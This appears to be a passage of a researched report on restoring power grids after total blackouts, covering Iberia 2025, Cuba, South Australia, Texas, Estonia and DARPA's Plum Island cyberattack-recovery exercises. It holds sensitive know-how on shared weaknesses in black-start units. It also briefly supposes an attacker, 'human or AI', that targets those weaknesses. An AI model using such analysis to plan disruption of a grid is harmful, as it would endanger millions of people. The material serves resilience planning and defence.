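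CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) reports that videos and photographs show bullet holes, destroyed equipment and oil leaks, with serious damage at three or more substations. The state electricity company named two of these substations and listed lines that had gone out of service, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm in wars. Electricity and military experts who spoke to CyberScoop thought this damage alone was enough to explain the outages.

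U.S. Cyber Command has confirmed that it integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but it has not said that those effects included a power cut. In September 2026, the CIA's deputy director credited cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro, according to Matishak (2026), *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*. Those remarks concern intelligence, so they are not evidence about the blackout.

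The claim that hackers caused the blackout in Caracas rests mainly on unnamed officials and a hint from President Trump, who credited "a certain expertise that we have". The officials told the *New York Times* that American hackers cut off the city's power and could restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that former officials and security experts also saw "telltale signs" of a cyber operation. They may well be right, but none of them has published technical evidence that would let others check the claim.

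Accounts of the outage itself also conflict. The *New York Times* reported that most residents lost power briefly, while some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was captured went without it for up to 36 hours. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that there had been no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours.

If the officials' account is correct, hackers caused the short outage across the city and weapons caused the longer one near the base. Earl Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, suggested to CyberScoop that the physical damage may have been meant to stop the Venezuelans from restoring power quickly. Slowik thinks the Kyiv attackers had much the same aim, though they had only software. Even so, the longest reported outage in Caracas lasted a day and a half. The named substations operated at 69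 kilovolts or less, far below the voltage of a major transmission substation, and damage at that level does not necessarily take months to repair or bypass.

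## Spain and Portugal 2025: restarting a grid after total collapse

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The collapse was accidental and was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. Over 50 million people had no electricity, some for about 16 hours. After the Ukrainian attacks, the transmission grid was still running, so crews only had to reconnect customers. In Spain and Portugal the transmission grid had shut down completely, and operators had to combine black start with help from France and Morocco, which still had power.

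A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of weaknesses, most of them in how Spain controlled voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the full 472-page report and covers the restoration in more detail.

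### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it to lower the voltage.

Spanish rules at the time had most solar and wind plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units while generating 100 will absorb only 10 if its output halves, even if the voltage is already too high. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbed. Relays then began to disconnect generators to protect them from overvoltage. The disconnected generators stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and tripped more generators. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts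 (GW) of generation in 78 seconds, about a tenth of the 25.6 GW of national demand reported by Digital Substation.

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, which left very little margin because some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. Others disconnected earlier than the rules permitted. According to a chapter of the panel's report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation under the European incident scale, which requires at least 30 seconds.

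Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it responds to frequency, not voltage. Spain's scheme has eight steps between 49.5 and 48 Hz, according to the *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente* by CNMC, the Spanish energy regulator. The first two steps disconnect the pumps at pumped-storage plants, and the other six disconnect customers. Frequency started to fall only at 12:33:19, when the cascade was well under way, and the last link to France opened five seconds later. In those few seconds, the scheme was correcting a shortage of generation that high voltage was still causing.

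Load shedding may even have made things worse. CNMC notes that disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises voltage. It can also disconnect small solar plants on the same feeders. More inertia would not have helped much either, because the peninsula still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe when the panel simulated it.

Operators could not intervene quickly enough. They had to decide on each connection of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was in use. They had also asked for another conventional power station to help control the voltage, but the Spanish government's investigation found that the fastest one available needed an hour and a half and was due to connect at 14:00. In Ukraine, staff could restore the grid by hand because conditions were no longer changing from second to second.

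The automatic opening of the lines between Spain and France was one protective measure that worked. The rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of southern France that lost it briefly. The separation did not save the peninsula, which became a large power island and collapsed within seconds, but it left a large, stable grid at the French border from which Spain could begin its recovery.

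### Sixteen hours of restoration

The table gives the main steps in Spanish time, which is an hour ahead of Portugal's. Most come from a timeline that ENTSO-E (2025) published within two weeks of the blackout. The earliest steps come from Modern Power Systems, and the number of Spanish islands comes from Power Peak Digest. The supply figures come from Power Technology and Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission grid operator.

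| Time | Since the collapse | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First line from France live again, in the west |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Link from Morocco live again |
| By about 13:30 | 1 hour | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black start |
| 13:35 | 1 hour | Eastern link from France live again |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 hours 40 minutes | First Portuguese black-start plant running |
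| 17:26 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Second Portuguese black-start plant running |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | First line from Spain to Portugal live again |
| 21:35 | 9 hours | Larger line to southern Portugal live again |
| Late evening | About 11 hours | About 61% of Spain's electricity back |
| 00:22 | 11 hours 50 minutes | Portugal's transmission grid complete |
| 04:00 | 15 hours 30 minutes | All Spanish transmission substations live |
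| 07:00 | 18 hours 30 minutes | 99.95% of Spanish demand back |

Spanish operators divided the work into three main areas. They brought power in from France and Morocco, and meanwhile tried to grow islands around hydroelectric plants inside the country. Growing several islands at once saves a lot of time. Suppose an island starts with 100 MW of generation and its operators follow the usual rule of adding demand in blocks of no more than 5%. If they add a block every five minutes, and new power stations start fast enough to keep up, the island doubles in size about every 70 minutes. It would need nine and a half hours to reach Spain's full demand, whereas eight such islands growing side by side would need about six. (The starting size and the five minutes are invented, and real operators often have to stop and fix something.)

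In Spain, black starts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring zones. Some units assigned to black start did not start, and some lines tripped repeatedly after crews energised them.

Solar power caused a less familiar problem because some inverters reconnect by themselves after a disturbance, once the grid voltage has been steady for a few minutes (typically three to five, according to the Spanish government's investigation). An operator with a 400 MW island might connect a district that needs 20 MW to keep the island's generators steady. If the district's rooftop panels start producing 15 MW a few minutes later, the generators are left with only 5 MW of that demand. If this happens in several districts, the island has too much generation and its frequency rises. The operator may be unable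 to see those panels or switch them off. The expert panel therefore wants clear rules on when distributed solar may reconnect during a restoration.

The panel recommends that transmission operators, distribution companies and power producers train together at least every three years. They would rehearse which plant sets the frequency in an island, how quickly to reconnect demand and how to synchronise one island with another, because misunderstandings here can severely delay restoration. The panel also wants mandatory, realistic tests of black-start units every three years, with real demand connected.

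### Portugal's first six hours

Portugal's only land neighbour is Spain, so it had no outside power for the first six hours. Its two black-start plants both failed at first, and neither succeeded until more than three and a half hours after the collapse. By then Spain had been receiving power from France for nearly that long.

The two plants eventually each supported a power island. The gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro restored power to parts of Greater Porto, according to Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain as focus turns to cause*, while the Castelo de Bode plant and lines from Spain supplied areas further south. ENTSO-E credits the first Spanish line with speeding up the recovery. Portugal finished before Spain, but it had less than a quarter as much demand to restore.

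Those six hours are a small example of what happens when every neighbouring grid is without power. Portugal could still restore power that day after two failed starts because crews had time to try again and Spain was recovering. If Spain had still been without power that evening, all of Portugal would have depended on those two power islands continuing to run.

### When the telephones fail

To reconnect a neighbourhood in a newly started island, the transmission operator energises a substation, the distribution company closes a feeder and a power station raises its output to match. They need to talk to each other at every step. In April 2025, the transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those at distribution companies and power stations failed. The panel lists this among the reasons the restoration took longer than it should have.

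It is hard to say how long the communications failure delayed restoration, but the delay would probably be longer after a cyberattack. Spanish and Portuguese transmission operators could still use their control systems to see and switch their own equipment. If hackers had disabled those systems, operators would have had to get every reading by voice, and many of the people they needed to call would have been out of reach. The Iberian blackout shows that losing power can cut people off even if no one tampers with the communications network.

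The panel recommends that grid operators and important generators be able to maintain voice communication and remote readings for at least 24 hours without public networks. That would have covered the whole Iberian restoration with several hours to spare, but not a black start lasting weeks, unless the backup sites also had a supply of fuel or crews could recharge their batteries.

The first services to fail were those with no backup. Electric trains stopped and traffic signals went dark. According to a Spanish newspaper report quoted in Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*, shops, airports and railway stations were also disrupted, but hospitals kept running. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts usually have batteries or generators, so they can drop out one by one over the following hours. Losing telecommunications prolongs the outage, which in turn exhausts more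 batteries.

### How much the outage cost in person-hours

Sixteen hours is the wait for the unluckiest customers, so multiplying it by the whole population would overstate the outage. A better estimate adds up the share of supply that was missing over time:

person-hours = population × sum of (average share missing × hours)

The table has three usable points for Spain: no supply at 12:33, about 61% restored after 11 hours and practically all of it after 18.5 hours. If supply returned steadily between these points, an average of 69.5% was missing for the first 11 hours and 19.5% for the next 7.5. The outage was therefore equivalent to everyone losing power for about nine hours (0.695 × 11 + 0.195 × 7.5 = 9.1).

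The average outage in Portugal was probably about as long, since supply stayed close to zero for almost four hours and the transmission grid was fully restored after twelve. For 50 million people, the total is about 450 million person-hours, roughly 130 times the upper estimate for Ukraine in 2015. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the population at nearly 60 million, which would raise the total to about 540 million.

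These numbers are rough. The share of demand restored is not the share of people reconnected, because a factory may use as much power as a small town, and supply surely did not return in straight lines. Even with a generous correction, the total is well below the 800 million person-hours that would have resulted if 50 million people had all been without power for 16 hours.

### Cuba, where the restarts collapsed

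Cuba has had to restart its grid with weak power stations and no neighbouring grid to draw power from. On 18 October 2024, its largest power station, Antonio Guiteras, failed and the national grid collapsed, leaving about 10 million people without power. Operators started small power islands and tried to use them to restart the bigger stations. The grid collapsed again the next morning, and there were further failures that weekend. Most of the country had power again early the following week. Cuba had at least four more national collapses by September 2025.

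Cuba has no cable to another country, so its operators can't draw start-up power or inertia from a neighbouring grid. Most of its large stations are old oil-fired steam plants that are slow to restart, so a trip during restoration may delay the work by most of a day. Fuel was also short, and the grid often couldn't meet demand even when it was working. With so little in reserve, the loss of one more generator could bring down everything crews had restored.

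To match the Iberian total of 450 million person-hours, those 10 million Cubans would have had to lose power for an average of 45 hours, which is plausible for an outage that lasted from Friday into the following week. The comparison is rough because many Cubans were already losing power for hours every day, and it is unclear when the blackout ended and the normal shortages resumed. But a country with a fifth as many people may well have lost about as many person-hours of power in a single collapse.

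### How far the Iberian timing carries over

The speed of the recovery was widely seen as a masterstroke, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The panel credits good procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved, according to pv Europe. The praise seems fair, given how many black starts failed along the way. The recovery is also good evidence that a total collapse need not lead to weeks without power. An attacker, human or AI, who blacked out a region this size without damaging the grid or staying in its systems might cause an outage of less than a day.

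Conditions were unusually good, though. The equipment survived, so nobody had to wait for a new transformer. France was ready to supply power within 11 minutes. Transmission operators could trust the data on their screens, and it was a mild spring day.

Stockton counts Iberia among the past cascades that occurred without any "help" from an enemy, and nobody interfered with the restart either. Several of the Spanish attempts at black start still failed, so an intruder would not need to defeat every attempt to cause serious delay. The regions where attempts failed recovered because they bordered areas that already had power. If France and Morocco had been dark too, those regions would have had to wait for one of the surviving islands to reach them.

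## South Australia 2016 and Texas 2021: black-start units that failed

Several black starts failed in Spain and Portugal, but operators could draw power from France and Morocco while they tried again. South Australia could also draw power from a neighbouring grid in September 2016, when both of its contracted restart services failed during a statewide blackout. Texas came within minutes of total collapse in February 2021, during a cold spell that impaired most of its black-start units. Texas has only small links to neighbouring grids, so it could have expected much less help restarting.

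### How South Australia went dark

On 28 September 2016, two tornadoes knocked out three transmission lines in South Australia almost simultaneously. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO's) report on the blackout that followed, describes six voltage dips within about two minutes. Wind turbines can ride through such dips, but the control settings at eight wind farms set a limit on how many they could ride through in quick succession, and AEMO had not known about it. Those farms cut their output when they reached the limit, and a ninth recovered too slowly. Together, the nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

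Power from neighbouring Victoria rushed in to fill the gap, and a relay disconnected the main link, the Heywood Interconnector. That left the state as an island with a shortfall of 966 MW, more than half its demand. Frequency fell by about 6 Hz per second, twice as fast as the automatic load shedding could handle. At 4:18 p.m., 850,000 customers lost power. (Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, half an hour ahead of the state's own.)

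### Why both restart services failed

AEMO had contracted two gas-turbine power stations, Quarantine and Mintaro, to provide black start. At Quarantine, a small generator was supposed to start a larger one, which would then supply start-up power to the big stations around Torrens Island. The small generator started, but a breaker tripped when staff at ElectraNet, the transmission company, tried to connect it to the larger one. After three attempts, the breaker had used up the stored energy that operates it, and a crew had to go to the site the next morning to reset it.

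The order of switching caused the failure. In tests, staff connected the larger unit's transformers first and then started the small generator, so the voltage rose gradually. During the blackout, they brought the small generator up to full voltage first. Connecting the transformers then produced a sudden rush of current, which led to a signal that tripped the breaker. ElectraNet had written one procedure for tests and another for real blackouts, so the tests Quarantine passed had not used the emergency sequence. AEMO had copies of both procedures, but the staff involved in testing did not know the two differed.

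Mintaro needed an emergency diesel generator to run the equipment that starts its main turbine. The diesel started automatically after the blackout and broke down five seconds later, probably because of a nearby lightning strike.

AEMO found that the loss of Mintaro did not delay the restoration, because Mintaro could not have restarted the large Torrens Island units alone. It would first have had to start other small generators, most of which were also unavailable, or join an island built around Quarantine. The state nominally had two restart services, but Mintaro was of little use unless Quarantine or some third station also worked.

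### Power from Victoria

The Heywood lines were still live on the Victorian side. Within 12 minutes of the blackout, AEMO and ElectraNet had decided to try outside-in restoration and black start in parallel, so they did not have to change plans when Quarantine failed. Crews and operators established a path from Victoria to Torrens Island by 6:28 p.m., and the first customers got power back at about 7 p.m.

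About 40% of the demand that the damaged network could carry was back by 8:30 p.m., and 80–90% by midnight. AEMO considered this in line with other recent restorations, such as Turkey's in 2015 (80% in six and a half hours) and Hawaii's in 2008 (80% in 15 hours). Some customers in the north waited much longer for repairs to the lines, and the last of them got full supply back on 11 October.

Operators stopped reconnecting customers for about half an hour that evening because the flow over the link from Victoria was 100 MW above the 300 MW they then considered safe. They resumed when local power stations came online. Operators could not use a second link to Victoria, a direct-current cable called Murraylink, at the start because it needs a live grid at both ends.

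If supply returned steadily between the reported points, the outage up to midnight was equivalent to the whole state losing power for about 5.2 hours. That is about 9 million person-hours for 1.7 million people, not counting the longer outages in the north.

AEMO estimates that a working service at Quarantine would have let the Torrens Island units start about an hour earlier. The failure caused so little delay because Victoria still had power. Quarantine's service did not return until 11 a.m. the next day, nearly 19 hours after the blackout. If South Australia had waited for it, the total would have reached 32 million person-hours without power before the main restart began. That is probably too pessimistic, since ElectraNet would have had more reason to send a crew at night. Quarantine's owner also offered to run several of its small generators together, but AEMO declined because nobody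 had tested this.

### Nine minutes in Texas

In Texas, a shortage of generation developed over hours. An arctic front reached the state in mid-February 2021, and power stations began to fail as equipment froze and gas supplies fell. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, kept it from collapsing.

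At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered its first cut in demand, of 1,000 MW. More power stations failed, and the frequency kept falling even after a second cut of the same size. It dropped below a threshold, and if it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation. Losing that much could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators ordered further cuts, and the frequency rose above the threshold after a little over four minutes. *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation by Coleman, a technical adviser at NERC, gives the lowest frequency as 59.3 Hz. Automatic load shedding in Texas starts at about that level.

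Load shedding worked in Texas because frequency on its much larger grid fell slowly enough to give operators minutes to act. In South Australia, frequency fell from 50 to 47 Hz in about half a second.

The cuts still peaked at 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

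### What a full restart would have faced

All 28 of Texas's black-start units at the time used natural gas as their main fuel. During the storm, 23 of them (82%) had outages or were otherwise impaired, according to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, a press report on the regulators' findings. They may not all have been impaired at the same time, and a unit with reduced output may still be able to start another power station. But if the grid had collapsed, ERCOT would have had to work out which units were usable during a statewide blackout, and the list would have been short and changing.

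According to the same press report, a total blackout could have lasted weeks. That estimate is rough and has no published model behind it, but the conditions make it believable. Spain needed most of a day to restore power in far better conditions, without the frozen power stations and failing gas supply that Texas had. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW, while the grid operator for the central United States imported nearly 13,000 MW from its eastern neighbours during the same storm. The Texas links also use direct current, and any that work like Murraylink could not have started a dead grid.

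Suppose a full restart had taken two weeks, or 336 hours, with supply returning steadily, so that on average half of it was missing. The 26 million or so people on the ERCOT grid would then have lost about 4.4 billion person-hours of supply. The actual cuts came to at most about 430 million person-hours, even if all 4.5 million people affected lost power for four full days. By this estimate, load shedding reduced the damage at least tenfold. The two weeks are an assumption, but a restart would have had to finish in under a day and a half to match the actual loss.

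### Gas needs electricity, and electricity needs gas

After the storm, US regulators examined whether Texas could restart its grid in extreme cold. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) draws on documents and interviews from nine electricity and gas companies. ERCOT had shown through simulations that it had enough black-start units, but it had assumed that the gas supply would not be interrupted during the blackout.

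This assumption is hard to defend. Most gas production and processing plants in the state run on grid electricity, and few have enough backup power to run without it. In 2021, ERCOT's emergency power cuts disconnected gas facilities that supplied power stations. In a total blackout, many power stations could not restart until they got gas from plants that themselves need grid power.

Fuel stored on site can break this loop. Some of the black-start units can burn oil as well as gas, and keep enough oil to run at full output for 72 to 96 hours. ERCOT planned to require at least 72 hours' worth from 2024, with exemptions if it could not find enough units that met the requirement. But several companies said their units burn oil faster than trucks can replace it, and one needs 7 to 20 days to refill its tanks. If a unit ran at a third of full output, three days of fuel might last somewhat less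 than nine days, because turbines are less efficient at low output. This would be plenty for a restart like Spain's, but may be too little for one that takes weeks.

Some units can't use the oil if the gas supply fails during a blackout, because they have to start on gas before switching fuels or need outside electricity to start on oil. The Texas rules for rationing gas put homes first and give black-start units no priority over other power stations. This protects homes that heat with gas, but in a total blackout it could delay the return of the electricity that many of them need to run their heating.

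### When backups share a weakness

Additional black-start units help much less if one event can disable all of them. Let p be the chance that a unit fails for reasons of its own, n the number of units, and c the chance of a shared problem that disables every unit. The chance that all of them fail is then

P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Suppose each unit fails one time in 20. With two units and no shared problem, both fail one time in 400, or 0.25%. Adding a shared problem with a 1% chance raises that to about 1.2%. Buying two more units of the same kind lowers it only to about 1.0%, because the shared problem now accounts for nearly all of the risk. Spending the same money on a unit with a different fuel, at a site with different weather, would help more. (These percentages are invented, and real shared problems usually disable some units and spare others.)

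In Texas, the shared problems were cold and gas. In South Australia, it was partly bad luck that both black-start services were out on the same day, because lightning probably disabled Mintaro, while Quarantine's faulty procedure would have failed in good weather too. The clearest shared weakness there was the setting at the eight wind farms, which helped cause the blackout. AEMO notes that many wind farms use the same mass-produced turbines, so one feature or fault can disconnect many of them at once. The same applies to batteries, solar inverters and the relays in the Kyiv attack.

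The past rate of storms or gas shortages does not give c for an attack, because an attacker can look for a supplier, control system or fuel source that several units share, and can wait for a week when some units are already out of service. A capable AI might find these shared dependencies faster by comparing large numbers of contracts, manuals and network diagrams. Utilities could use AI in the same way, and they have better access to the documents. AEMO already had the two procedures whose difference stopped Quarantine, and comparing them would have revealed the problem. But removing a weakness often takes longer than finding it, particularly if the fix is another pipeline or power station.

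### What a test proves

US reliability rules require black-start units to show that they can start and energise a dead busbar (the conductors where lines and generators meet at a substation), but a real restart involves much more.

| How far the test goes | What it shows | What may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Backup diesel starts | The station can run its own pumps and controls | The main generator |
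| Unit energises a dead busbar | It can produce a steady voltage without the grid | Transformers and lines further along the path |
| Unit starts the next power station | The cranking path works | Frequency control with real customers connected |
| Island supplies customers and rejoins the grid | Generators and operators can keep it stable | Fuel, staffing and equipment in a long or severe emergency |

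FERC and NERC's 2023 study found that companies that went beyond the required test used the results to improve their restoration plans. It also recommended starting units entirely on their alternate fuel, which would reveal any hidden dependence on gas or outside power. After the South Australian blackout, AEMO recommended regular, separate tests of the small generators that begin a restart, with procedures as close as possible to those used in a real restart.

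Even a realistic test is weak evidence of how long a generator will keep running. Port Lincoln, a coastal town in South Australia, has three generators that can supply it when its transmission line is down. All three passed a test the day before the storm. They restored power to the town on the evening of the storm, but two failed less than six hours later in the extreme weather. The third could not keep the frequency steady alone, and the town lost power again until a crew repaired the line two days after the blackout.

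Realistic tests are difficult because operators have to separate part of a working grid, and a mistake could cut off customers. nettg.pl's *PSE i czeski operator ČEPS pomyślnie przetestowały odbudowę systemu po blackoucie* describes a test that the Polish and Czech transmission operators completed on 22 September. With Czech support, Polish operators isolated a path to a large power station, started the station, connected it to the path and then rejoined everything to the European grid. Because they practised outside-in restoration, the test is good evidence that Poland could make use of help from a neighbour, but little evidence of what would happen if the neighbour had also lost power. The staff also followed programmes that engineers had prepared for the day, whereas after a real collapse they would first have to find out what still worked.

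### Buying restart capacity in more places

Estonia's grid operator, Elering, has decided that it relies on too few plants for a restart. In April 2026 it began consulting on a plan to buy black-start capacity near the main centres of demand, so that operators could start restoring power in several regions at once, according to ERR News' *Estonia's grid operator boosts restart capability to recover from major outages*. Elering cites the Iberian blackout and the risk of attacks on its cables and lines to other countries. The new service will partly or wholly replace one for which Elering pays €60 million a year, and Elering expects it to cost about the same in the long run.

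ERR's *Elering testis elektrisüsteemi töökindlust* reports that the plan is for 900 MW of power stations around the country by 2035, when Estonia's older oil-shale plants will have closed. Elering tested one of its existing restart options on 15 July 2026.

Spreading the units out protects against a storm, a fire or a break-in at one site, but not against a fuel shortage. Elering's chief executive thinks gas plants are the most suitable type. If most of the 900 MW runs on gas, Estonia could end up with many sites that depend on the same fuel, as Texas did. Storing fuel at each site would reduce that risk. A mix of technologies would too, although attackers also target small generators, as they did in Poland in 2025.

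### Starting from a battery

A battery needs no fuel delivery during the first hours and can respond in seconds. On 22 June 2026, engineers in Quzhou, eastern China, used one to restart a 110-kilovolt substation (江, 徐 and 孙, *华东首次构网型储能“黑启动”试验在浙完成*, 2026). The battery's grid-forming inverters raised the voltage gradually from zero, much as Quarantine's small generator did in tests. The engineers then reconnected a factory's production load, vehicle chargers and local solar panels, kept the island stable and synchronised it with the main grid.

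This reached the last row of the table on a small scale. It also suggests that wind and solar plants could help in a blackout instead of sitting idle. In South Australia, AEMO could not use wind farms to restart the isolated north because their turbines needed an existing stable voltage. A grid-forming battery strong enough for the area could have provided that voltage.

Restarting a region takes much more than restarting a substation. A battery that stores 100 megawatt-hours can supply 20 MW for five hours, and if other generators have not started by then, the island loses power again. The battery may also start with much less than a full charge. In Texas, a total collapse would have followed hours of severe shortage, when operators had good reason to drain the batteries to keep customers connected. A battery meant for black start therefore needs a reserve kept only for that purpose, and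 its owner will want payment for keeping it.

### Britain's target

Most of these measures concern particular units, but Great Britain has also set a target for how quickly power must be restored. The Electricity System Restoration Standard, which the government introduced in 2021, requires the system operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all demand within five days. The operator has until 31 December 2026 to develop this capability.

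The standard is useful because it requires the operator to plan the whole restoration sequence, including communications and the order in which regions recover. But it allows a much longer outage than the one in Iberia. If supply returned steadily to 60% after one day and 100% after five, the outage would be equivalent to everyone losing power for 36 hours, compared with about nine in Spain. For Britain's roughly 67 million people, that would be 2.4 billion person-hours, more than five times the Iberian total.

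A full test would require blacking out Britain, so the evidence that it meets the standard will have to come from models and partial tests. ERCOT also had models showing that it could restart its grid, but they left out the loss of gas. A British model would be more convincing if it assumed that some black-start units fail together and that an attacker chooses which ones.

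## The Plum Island exercises: restarting a grid with the attacker still inside

In Spain, Portugal and South Australia, black starts failed even though nobody was trying to stop them. Between 2017 and 2020, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran seven exercises in which crews had to restart a grid while hackers kept attacking it. *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that few utilities would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. The researchers therefore built a small grid that they could attack and black out as often as they liked. It was on Plum Island, off the eastern tip of Long Island in New York.

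### A grid built to be attacked

DARPA's RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) aimed to let utilities restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. Tim Yardley of the University of Illinois, who led work on the test grid, told a US Senate committee in October 2018 why the programme was needed. He said utilities could handle the logistics of a traditional black start but were not ready for one in which they could not trust their own systems, according to the magazine of the electricity meter maker Landis+Gyr (2018).

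The best-documented exercise is the fourth, which ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 and involved more than 100 people. The test grid had two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B, each with its own control centre. The substations sat in trailers, and the grid had 40 or 50 breakers, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. The lines carried real power at 13.2 kilovolts, a typical voltage for local distribution, so crews had to keep the supply stable while dealing with malware.

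In the scenario, a cyberattack had blacked out the region a month earlier, and the backup batteries at power stations and substations had run out. The planners also assumed that crews might have no internet. Utilities such as Duke Energy and the New York Power Authority sent staff to restore the power. Researchers from seven DARPA-funded projects helped them with experimental tools, while a red team played the attackers.

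*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) reports that on the first day, the US energy secretary ordered Utility B to keep one derelict building supplied whatever else happened. Inflatable dancing figures on its roof showed whether it had power. The secretary has a real legal power to give such orders, which override a utility's normal restoration plan. Such an order makes sense for a military base or a major hospital, but everyone else may wait longer if crews have to supply one building before they start the next power station.

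### Seven days in November

Utility B first restored power to the building by hand. Its staff assumed they could not trust their computers and sent workers out to switch the equipment, as the Ukrainian companies had done in 2015. The two utilities then extended cranking paths from their diesel generators, one substation at a time, so that the building would have two sources of power. By the sixth day they had synchronised their grids, but CyberScoop's reporter found them struggling to keep the combined grid stable.

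The researchers lost a day investigating what they believed was an attack but was actually a quirk in how the grid was running. "It was just a giant false positive for a day," said Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, in Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). If a mistake like that delayed the return of power to a district of 100,000 people by a day, it would add 2.4 million person-hours without power, more than two-thirds of the upper estimate for the whole Ukrainian outage of 2015.

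On the sixth day, the organisers released malware that erased data, and participants had to rebuild much of their network configuration. Utility B also lost power in an attack that day, so crews had to rebuild a path from Utility A to the building. Newman (2018) describes an attack that opened the breakers at all seven low-voltage substations and blacked out the whole test grid. She appears to date it to the seventh day, so it was probably a separate outage. Crews had restored the building's power by the end of that day.

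It therefore took six days to give the building a double supply, and crews then lost power at least once more, probably twice. These figures are a poor guide to how long a real restart would take, because the red team adjusted its attacks to the defenders' progress. It had prepared about ten days' worth of attacks for a seven-day exercise and used harder ones whenever the crews were doing well. Defense One's reporter concluded that the operators were "nearly foreordained" to succeed by a narrow margin. Restoring power within seven days is therefore weak evidence that RADICS had met its seven-day aim.

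If the whole grid did go dark on the seventh day, crews rebuilt a path to the building in less than a day during the last restart, after needing most of a week the first time. They may have been lucky, or the red team may have eased off. But the crews had also spent days finding out which equipment they could trust, and they would have kept much of that knowledge after the blackout.

### The order of work

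DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) quotes Weiss as saying that a cyberattack can do two things to a grid: make equipment behave unexpectedly and give operators false information. If their screens show that a substation has power when it has none, for example, nobody tries to restore it. Crews restarting a grid with the attacker still inside therefore have to check both which equipment works and whether the information they receive about it is accurate.

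Crews first isolate the equipment they want to use by cutting its data connections to everything they have not checked. Otherwise, an infected device connected to a clean one could reinfect it almost immediately, according to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020). Crews still need to talk to one another, so the RADICS teams set up emergency networks that had no link to the internet or the public telephone system.

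Next, crews work out which devices they can trust. DARPA's researchers built software that maps a grid's devices, checks their settings and looks for malware. A sensor from another DARPA programme picked up the faint radio signals a controller gives off and compared them with the pattern its normal software produces. Crews need tools like these because most grid devices have no built-in way to extract evidence of an intrusion, and it is hard to take a device out of service to examine it. When a crew can't establish that a device is clean, the safest course is to replace it or do without it.

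The third step is to build a small island from a black-start unit and a few devices that have passed the checks. A smaller island is less likely to contain a compromised device. If 1% of the devices that pass are compromised, an island with 50 of them has a 61% chance of being clean, but one with 500 has a chance of less than 1%. (The 1% is invented, and the calculation treats each device as independent.) Technicians can also set breakers to local control, which blocks remote commands on most of them.

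Crews then check the island's readings independently. If a screen shows a closed breaker, they measure whether there is voltage on the far side. Some of the RADICS tools used physical measurements like this instead of the grid's own data, because an intruder in the control system cannot alter them. One team brought a weather balloon that could detect the hum of live equipment from 500 feet up, but rain grounded it when reporters visited.

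According to the T&D World article, one of these tools, GridState, has given crews an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise so far. The article's author, Craig Miller, is chief scientist at the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), which developed GridState, so others should confirm this claim before utilities rely on it.

If the readings agree, crews can extend the island to the next substation and repeat the process. Joining another utility's island is harder because the two grids have to match electrically and each company has to rely on the other's checks. On Plum Island, the two utilities began sharing threat reports only after a few days.

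### What checking costs

Suppose a cranking path runs through ten substations, and switching takes 15 minutes at each. Without checks, power reaches the far end in 2.5 hours. If a single crew also spends two hours checking each substation before energising it, power takes 22.5 hours to get there.

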